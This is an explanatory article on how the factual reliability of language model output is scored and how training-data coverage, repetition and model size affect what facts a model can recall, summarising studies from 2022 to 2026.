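# Factual reliability of language model explanations and the effect of training data coverage

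## What factual reliability means and how it is scored

The factual reliability of a language model is how far a reader can depend on the factual statements in its output. A language model is a computer program that calculates, for a given text, the probability of every word or piece of a word that could come next. It writes by choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to explain technical concepts and summarise research literature. Their prose is nearly always fluent, even when the content is wrong. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood from a model a hallucination. How often hallucinations occur depends partly on coverage, the amount of training text that bears on a fact or topic.

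### How a model comes to hold facts

Most of a language model's factual content comes from pretraining, one of the stages in which developers build it. During pretraining, the model predicts each word in an enormous collection of documents from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next words slightly more probable. No step checks whether a sentence is true, but facts still end up in the weights because encoding them improves the predictions. For example, the number after "the boiling point of ethanol is" becomes much easier to predict once the weights encode it.

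Later training shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a current version of this process, in which developers train the model on filtered data from diverse sources, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to produce a long chain of reasoning before it replies.

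A model can be trained to earn high grades without being trained to be accurate. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that standard reinforcement learning from human preferences does not focus on factuality. They re-ran five training methods that other researchers had designed to improve factuality, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each. Only two gains were significant, one of them small and the other an artefact of very short answers. They used a small model and shorter training runs than the original papers, so the result does not rule out gains at a larger scale.

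"Closed-book" questions test parametric recall, which is a model's ability to answer from its weights without consulting documents. The model can also abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know." Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on such questions than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and places what it finds in the model's input, next to the question. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, used a simple version in which they gave the model five numbered Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and told it to write a biography from those passages only and to cite them. The model can still make mistakes when selecting facts from the passages or connecting them.

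### Four things a claim can be

A claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false. When people call a claim reliable, they may mean that it is likely given the training text, that a cited source supports it, that current experts accept it, or that it is true. A claim usually has all of these properties or none of them, but when it has only some, whether it counts as reliable depends on which property the test measures.

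In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated his figure for three decades. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working with better preparations, counted 46, which is correct. So in 1950 experts accepted a false claim, and by 1960 they had dropped it. A language model trained on the libraries of 1960 would probably still have produced the old figure, because thirty years of publications giving 48 outweighed four years giving 46, and a citation to Painter would have supported it. If the same model wrote "46" and cited Painter, the claim would be true and accepted by experts, but the cited source would contradict it.

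Most automatic scores measure whether a source supports a claim. Most current scoring methods descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which deliberately measures whether a given body of text supports a statement, because sources conflict and users differ in which ones they trust. This makes scoring feasible, but the result depends heavily on the source. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographical claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. A false claim can also be labelled as supported, since *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a cited source may itself be outdated or disputed.

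### Splitting a text into claims and scoring it

A long explanation usually mixes right and wrong statements, so a single label for the whole text isn't very informative. Labeling each sentence is also too coarse. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information, so they split each text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic facts, one each for her birthplace, birth year and prizes. A checker then looks for evidence on each fact and labels it.

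In the original study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each text, and other annotators marked every fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that came within two percentage points of the human scores. Later pipelines clean the claims further. For example, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues, 2026) also restores missing context to each claim and removes irrelevant and duplicate claims.

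Three numbers summarise the labels:

- Factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text
- Factual recall = needed facts that the text contains ÷ all needed facts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model explains how a hash table works. A reviewer extracts ten claims and finds support for eight, which makes precision 0.80. A specialist has listed twelve facts that a good explanation needs, and six of them appear, which makes recall 0.50. F1 is then 0.80 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.62. (Eight claims had support and only six needed facts appeared, so at least some of the supported material was beside the point.)

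F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A one-sentence answer that contains a single needed fact and no errors has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.08. Its F1 is 0.15, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.54.

Precision should not be reported alone, because a model can raise it by writing less and keeping to statements nobody would dispute. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested shortened its biographies to about one sentence, with fewer than one supported claim on average. After irrelevant claims were removed, it had the best precision of all the variants (0.372, against 0.283 for the starting model) and the worst F1 (0.036, against 0.325). A model can also raise its precision by adding claims that are supported but do not address the request. For each method that produced long biographies, between 178 and 223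 of the 490 biographies contained such claims.

A developer can guard against this by publishing the number of correct claims per response next to the error rate. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering the GPT-5 models of 2025, reports both. GPT-5-main got a smaller share of its claims wrong than the older GPT-4o (9.6% against 12.9%), but it also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8). Its lower error rate may therefore come partly from saying less.

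Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts a good answer needs. Wei and colleagues avoided this decision in SAFE, their 2024 system, by fixing a target number of facts, K, and defining recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. In the hash-table example, setting K to twelve gives a recall of 0.67 instead of 0.50, because all eight supported claims count, whether or not they are needed. The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims in a pool of model answers, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool could change the same answer's score by more than 0.1.

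Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead listed reference facts from retrieved documents and had a model rate each fact from 1 to 5, once for its relevance to the question and once for how central it is to the topic. Facts with higher ratings count more in the recall score. Without this weighting, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reached 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall on one set of varied prompts. On another set the two scores were about equal, so how incomplete the answers are depends a good deal on the kind of question.

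### Where splitting fails

Some sentences do not yield a checkable claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies advanced in both fields, or that each advanced in only one. Their extraction tool, Claimify, discards a sentence if the surrounding text does not settle its meaning. This is safer than guessing, but it leaves the vaguest parts of an explanation out of its score.

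Other claims change truth value when taken out of their paragraph. In another of their examples, a podcast episode about electric vehicles features John Smith's support for government regulations. The shortened claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may be false if Smith opposes regulation of something else. Technical writing often includes such limits, such as when a result holds only at a certain temperature or for one class of algorithm.

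Keeping qualifiers, such as dates, inside the claim creates a different problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the whole sentence counts as one claim, a wrong year means it gets no credit for a correct population figure. TriQua stores the core statement and its qualifiers separately and scores each. On 157 biographies, this brought the automatic score slightly closer to the human one, with an average error of 0.082 against 0.090 for VeriScore, a widely used scorer that keeps qualifiers inside the claim.

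There is also no natural place to stop splitting claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split further until it yields "California exists". Such trivial truths raise precision. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that studies conflict on whether splitting helps fact-checking at all.

The most serious failure is a text that misleads even though each of its sentences is true. Chiang and Lee show a model's biography of Dick Hanley that combines a swimmer's birth year with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the paragraph scores 100% even though the person it describes never existed. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, produced the effect on purpose by rearranging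 true events in story summaries so that causes and effects appeared to change. They measured how often a scorer ranked the faithful version above the rearranged one, where 50% is chance. The FActScore method did so 50.5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, reading each text as a whole, did so 64.2% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better at reading the whole text, but a method that checks claims one at a time cannot improve on this task because it discards the order of events before checking begins.

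Omission can mislead in the same way. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts survive a discussion among several models, and found that losing caveats or counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading, even when many survived. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from engineering. A model described the shake-down testing of a microphone array before its deployment, and a specialist called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the primary test, which had produced most of the lessons that improved the array. The model's developer also noticed that crucial information was missing, but overlooked an error in the order of the tests that the specialist caught.

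### Agreement between raters

All of these scores rest on somebody's labels, human or automatic, so researchers check whether two raters label the same claims alike. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them. If two raters each mark 90% of claims as supported, they will agree on 82% of claims even if they assign the labels at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

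Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the Amatya study, two researchers labelled 300 claims independently and agreed on 78%, with a kappa of 0.50. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.56, so the raters exceeded chance by 0.22, half of the possible 0.44. Their agreement was moderate even though they had designed the study and were judging only whether evidence supported a short claim.

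Annotators agree more with practice. Three annotators who sorted sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson by whether they contained factual claims raised their agreement from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and also corrects for chance. When nearly all claims carry the same label, p_e is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so Jung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is more stable. No agreement statistic measures correctness, since annotators can share a mistake. In 1950, for example, two biologists would have agreed perfectly that humans have 48 chromosomes, although the correct number is 46.

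### What came after FActScore

FActScore rests on three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is undisputed, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. It used biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. Explanations of technical concepts fit much less well, and most later work relaxes at least one of the assumptions. SAFE replaced Wikipedia with web search and added the target K. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences to do so. Amatya and colleagues still chose VeriScore in October 2026, and their audit suggests that it underestimates precision. Where both human raters agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

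A newer approach starts by defining the answer a reader needs. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a good answer as a structure that can include single facts, lists in which every item matters, lists in which a few items suffice, and processes whose steps must come in order. Fixed rules turn this structure into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the answer names at least two of seven valid options. Essential content carries 60% of the weight, and a contradiction lowers the score more than an omission does. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7% on everyday questions about photographs. These rubrics can detect a missing step or a reversed sequence, which claim-by-claim precision cannot. However, people must check what a complete answer to each question contains, and few people can do this for a specialised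 technical topic.

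## How repetition in training text becomes knowledge a model can recall

How well a model does on a factual test depends first on what pretraining left in its weights (also called parameters). Each adjustment of the weights after a batch of text is one training step. A fact mentioned in ten documents gets roughly ten chances to affect the weights, and in between the model trains on millions of passages about other things.

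### One fact during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts by training it on invented ones, which could not already have been in its data. They had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions (checkpoints) are public, and added the same passage to a training batch ten times, 100 steps apart. After each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence, such as "Zorgon's leadership" in a sentence about political reform on Mars.

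Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps. The probability then sank again while the model trained on other text, but the next exposure added to whatever was left. The loss followed a simple rule:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

Here t counts the steps since the last peak, and a larger a means faster forgetting. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two times, so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting slows, but the fitted line eventually reaches zero.

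Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from this. If the gain from one mention vanishes before the next mention arrives, the model has to learn the fact from scratch each time, and longer training doesn't help. If mentions come closer together, the gains add up until the model produces the fact. Facts that appear exactly once are the extreme case, and one theory of why models guess is based on them. The researchers extrapolated the threshold from invented passages, and they expect it to differ between facts, depending, for instance, on how many related facts are in the data.

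A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) gained no more from a new passage than one trained on 170 billion. Larger corpora therefore probably help because they bring more facts above the threshold. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened the estimated time until a gain disappeared, counted in training tokens, by a factor of dozens.

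A team from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions found a similar "update-and-forget" loop for skills, according to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*. One experiment kept the number of examples of a rare task constant and lengthened only the gaps between them. Narrow models lost more of the signal across the longer gaps than wide ones did. The proposed reason is that frequent tasks cause large changes to the weights until the model has mastered them, which a small model never does. The result supports the account of forgetting only by analogy, because the tasks studied, such as modular addition, follow a rule that a model can discover, while an isolated fact does not.

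### Why varied wording matters

A model can store a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on these biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, always in the same order, the models reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

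To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. With the fixed biographies, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to everything earlier in the text (born on this date, studied at that university) instead of to the person. A question supplies only the name, so this link didn't help the model answer. After training on the five shuffled versions, the classifier could identify nearly every attribute as soon as the name had appeared. The results for birth dates fit this explanation, since the birth date always came right after the name and the models got it right 33% of the time even with fixed biographies.

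Varying the order of sentences helped at least as much as varying their wording. Accuracy reached 41% with five rewordings in a fixed order and 70% with five orderings of the same sentences. When only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for the others as well. Models may therefore recall facts about obscure people more accurately because people write about famous ones in many ways. Mixing questions into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with a single biography per person.

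In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) kept the number of exposures about equal and varied only how many contexts each fact appeared in. Their models were tiny, and their "facts" were 100 pairs of symbols placed in ten kinds of random sequence. When the position of the fact varied between contexts, models trained on each fact in only one or two contexts usually failed to recall it in a new one, and further training did not fix this. When the position was always the same, low variety only delayed learning. High variety also slowed learning. After 3,000 steps, recall was best for facts with a moderate number of contexts, and facts with many contexts caught up only later. A fact with few mentions, each phrased differently, might therefore take longer to learn than a fact with the same number of mentions in similar words, though nobody has shown this at the scale of a commercial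 model.

Exact copies of a passage teach a model less than their number suggests. In the OLMo experiment, identical passages raised the probability more at first than paraphrases did, but the gain also faded faster (in mid-training, the decay constant a was 0.25 for copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the test sentence repeated the planted one word for word). By the end of the measurements, the two gains were about equal. Chang and colleagues offer this as one reason why removing duplicates from the training data produces better models.

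### How much the weights can hold

Storage sets another limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, measured it in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer, so identifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. An invented person in their data has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Together these come to about 47 bits. (The place of work follows from the employer and adds nothing.)

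Across many model sizes and data sets, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit per parameter when it presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's attributes occupy some 23 parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. Based on a rough guess about how much information such text carries, the two researchers believe this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

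Li tested real models on questions at seven levels of obscurity, keeping 1,311 of the original 1,400 after removing ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1. It would have been 0.0129 a month if the number of parameters needed for factual knowledge had fallen as fast as the number needed for reasoning.

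Li argues that a model can work out a proof or a translation from general skill, but has to store the year a student contest began. This is plausible, though storage may not be the only reason size helps. Larger models also gain more from each exposure and seem to keep more of it between exposures, and comparing finished models cannot separate these effects.

### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with software that matches names in text to database entries. Running it on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

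The document count is a crude measure, since only 33% of the 300 documents that the team checked by hand contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with ten thousand. Later work on references to papers fits an S-shaped curve to a similar relationship.

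Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare things are simply harder by looking at human accuracy, which was highest on the questions with the fewest documents. The people had the source text in front of them, so this shows that the questions were easy to answer from a page, but it doesn't measure how hard the facts are to remember. Whether the two names appeared together also mattered. Among facts with fewer than five joint mentions, the number of documents that mentioned only one name no longer predicted the model's accuracy.

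For a more direct test, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web corpus. They picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had started with few, because the first model had already done badly on those. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

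The team also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against model size for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, then extended the line. It reached human performance at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The article's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, so the estimate is loose. It is also based on only one family of models, from 2022.

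The general pattern has held up better than the figure of 10¹⁸ parameters. Li gives the example of Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could do this for more than one year. Models can now recall many more of the rarely mentioned facts known as the long tail, with far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters. But even a 1.6-trillion-parameter model still could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

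### One fact under several names

A count of how often Dante appears in training text usually includes every name that refers to him, but a model may recall a fact under one name and not another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject, taken from Wikipedia's redirects between titles. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ", but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Differences in spelling or accents seldom changed whether an answer was right. Aliases did so more often, and initials were especially troublesome, which is a problem for technical fields that rely on abbreviations. Models sometimes answered more accurately when given the less official name.

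For models with public training data, the team counted how often each entity appeared under any name and how often it appeared under the name used in the question. Each count predicted accuracy even after the team controlled for the other. For Pythia-12B, the remaining correlation was 0.14 for the entity and 0.07 for the name. These correlations are weak (0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation), but they recurred in most of the models. The main exception was questions that used the entity's standard name, which is the title of its Wikipedia article. For these questions, the name's frequency had almost no correlation with accuracy or a slightly negative one, while the entity's frequency still predicted higher accuracy.

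Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model neither keeps a separate copy of a fact for each name nor has one copy that it can recall equally well from every name. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which recall depended on the link between the name in the question and the rest of the text. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

### Adding and removing documents

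Correlations don't show whether the documents themselves cause the learning. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, changed the documents that came next and repeated that stretch of training. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the other documents. They first identified facts that the original model had learned by a certain checkpoint, meaning that it first answered them correctly there and continued to do so later.

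For simple facts such as the capital of France, researchers replaced every document in a stretch of the training text that mentioned both "France" and "Paris", which was between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts dropped, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, between 17% and 44% of the total, learning stopped completely. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in these tests, so general damage to the model cannot explain the result.

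Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the team used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question and replaced them with irrelevant ones. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from two science question sets. The table shows the percentage of the chosen questions that each model answered correctly.

| Questions | 1B, original documents | 1B, relevant ones replaced | 7B, original documents | 7B, relevant ones replaced |
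|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 80.6 | 50.6 |

Scores drop by 13 to 42 points but all stay well above the simplest baseline's 25% to 28%. Removing documents found by searching for meaning instead of keywords did less harm. The columns for the original documents show that models retrained on identical data answered only 78% to 90% of the questions correctly, although the original models had answered all of them correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable noise when many processors share the work. Whether a model has learned a borderline fact at a given moment therefore depends partly on chance.

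Adding documents also worked. When the team took documents that mentioned both names from the next stretch of training and moved them earlier, accuracy on those facts rose. It never reached 100%, although the original model had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint. Relevant documents make learning more likely but do not guarantee it, and removing them does not always prevent it. Mentions in earlier batches may have left some effect in the weights, which would fit the results of the experiments with invented passages. A model may also piece together a fact from several documents, none of which states it, and both search methods miss some relevant text.

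All of these changes occurred within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, in stretches of 150 to 500 steps. They show that documents cause a model to learn facts at that stage, but not how much of the effect would last to the end of pretraining. The 2022 retraining test covered a full run, but its intervention was much less targeted. Because the two studies have different weaknesses and reach the same conclusion, the causal claim is fairly secure.

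### What document counts miss

A document count gives equal weight to a careful encyclopedia article and a page of spam if both contain the right names. How well a model stores a fact also depends on the rest of the corpus. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text with one part of useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures, so worthless text mainly harms the storage of rarer facts. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the models had no other indication of which text was useful.

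Counts of documents that give the right answer also leave out documents that give a wrong one. In the chromosome example, a count of the papers that gave 46 would miss the much larger number that gave 48.

A count also doesn't measure variety, since a hundred copies of one press release add as much to it as a hundred independent accounts. Collecting more web text may not add much variety in the facts covered. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora and found that they ranked facts by coverage in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers use small models to rewrite rare but important text in several ways before training. Where developers do this, a count based on the public web will underestimate how often a fact appeared in the training data.

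When a fact appears in training also affects how well a model retains it. A model, particularly a small one, can retain less from ten mentions spread over a whole training run than from ten close together. Mentions late in training have less time to fade, and each remaining step erases less of them because developers usually make smaller weight adjustments towards the end. In the OLMo experiment, forgetting of exact copies slowed from 0.25 in mid-training to 0.20 late in training, and the difference disappeared when the team kept the size of the adjustments constant.

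Models can also lose facts after pretraining. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how rare knowledge gets lost or distorted during training and use. Li cites evidence that models retain fewer isolated facts after each stage of fine-tuning, so two models with the same pretraining data can differ in what they recall.

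## How accuracy falls as a topic gets rarer

Users usually can't count the training documents behind each fact in a model's answer, but they can much more easily look up how many works scholars have published on the topic. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well that number predicts a model's accuracy, and combined it with the model's size in a single formula.

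### Ten references on each of 24 topics

The team asked each of 38 models, some of them variants of the same model, to list ten scholarly references from memory on each of 24 topics. The topics were in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The team counted the works on each topic by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scholarly works. The health group went from health (8.5 million works) through infectious disease and malaria prevention to insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria (1,331 works). The rarest topic was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works.

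SourceVerify, an automatic checking service, searched several databases for each reference and compared it with the closest real work. Each field scored 1 if it matched, −1 if it was contradicted, and 0 if the service could not confirm it, with partial credit for near matches. The authenticity score is the weighted average over the fields present, with a minimum of zero. The weights are 0.25 each for title and identifier, 0.20 for authors, and 0.15 each for year and venue. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60.

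A language model then rated each reference as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0), and the team multiplied the two scores to get "quality". Ten real papers that are all only partly relevant would score 0.5, so a quality of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the references exist.

### The formula and its thresholds

The main analysis covered 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. They belong to four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). Sixteen models and 24 topics give 384 average scores, and the best-fitting curve was:

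quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the coefficients to make sense, and S is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, with σ(0) = 0.5.

To find the coverage a model needs for a quality of 0.5, set the expression in brackets to zero:

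log₁₀ S = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ P) ÷ 0.46

For a 70-billion-parameter model, log₁₀ P is 1.845, so log₁₀ S is 5.35 and S is about 220,000 works. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 800 works. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million works, far more than exist on any of the 24 topics. The next table shows the quality the formula predicts for three model sizes.

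| Topic | Works | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria | 1,331 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Predicted quality rises more slowly with coverage than with model size. Multiplying the number of works on a topic by ten raises it by at most 0.11, while multiplying the number of parameters by ten raises it by up to 0.35. Doubling a model's size has the same effect as multiplying the works on a topic by nine. Coverage still matters a great deal in practice because it varies so much between topics. The most common topic in the experiment had 270,000 times as many works as the rarest.

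The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.60). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05, while two Llama models with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.61 and 0.45. In the formula, a gap as large as the one between the two Llama models corresponds to about a 25-fold difference in published works, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to any particular model. The direction of the effect is more dependable, since quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55.

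### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula through superposition, the finding that neural networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and only N directions can be at right angles to one another in a space with N dimensions. With more than N concepts, some directions must overlap, so reading out one concept also picks up a little of the others. The typical overlap between random directions is about 1 ÷ √N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% for a million.

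A concept's signal gets stronger the more often training text mentions it. In this account, the model recalls the concept if its signal exceeds the interference from everything else. Rare concepts have the weakest signals, so they are the first to fall below the interference. A larger model has more dimensions and less overlap, so it can recall concepts with weaker signals.

The logarithms come from assuming that both effects follow power laws. If signal grows as a power of S and interference shrinks as a power of P, the signal-to-interference ratio is proportional to Pᵃ × Sᵇ, and its logarithm is a log P + b log S plus a constant. The team chose the sigmoid because it is convenient and keeps the result between 0 and 1, and did not derive it from superposition. They also cannot check each power law separately, because they can measure only the combined effect. Forgetting facts between mentions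 during pretraining could produce a similar curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the superposition mechanism in particular.

Li provides some indirect support with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. These models' accuracy on obscure facts tracked their total number of parameters (R² = 0.67) more closely than the number used for each word (0.41). We would expect this if facts are spread over all the weights, but a simple storage limit would explain it equally well.

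### From templates to obscure papers

At the bottom of the curve, which the researchers call the floor, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

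On the "ramp", the middle of the curve, many references are to real works but have some details wrong. The share of fully verified references rose from 30% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion, while the share that SourceVerify could not verify fell from 42% to 18% and 13%. Partly correct references make the middle of the curve the hardest part to score, because a real paper cited with errors can get the same mark as an invented one that happens to resemble a real paper.

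Further gains are small near the top, or "ceiling". Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but they had probably not reached the real limit, because DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85.

Li found a similar pattern in questions about single facts. Making a model ten times larger raised accuracy by 7 percentage points on the easiest of seven levels of obscurity, 30 points on the fourth and only 2 on the hardest. The method partly guarantees this result, because Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was largest at the middle levels and disappeared at the hardest, so reasoning seems to help only by making learned facts easier to recall.

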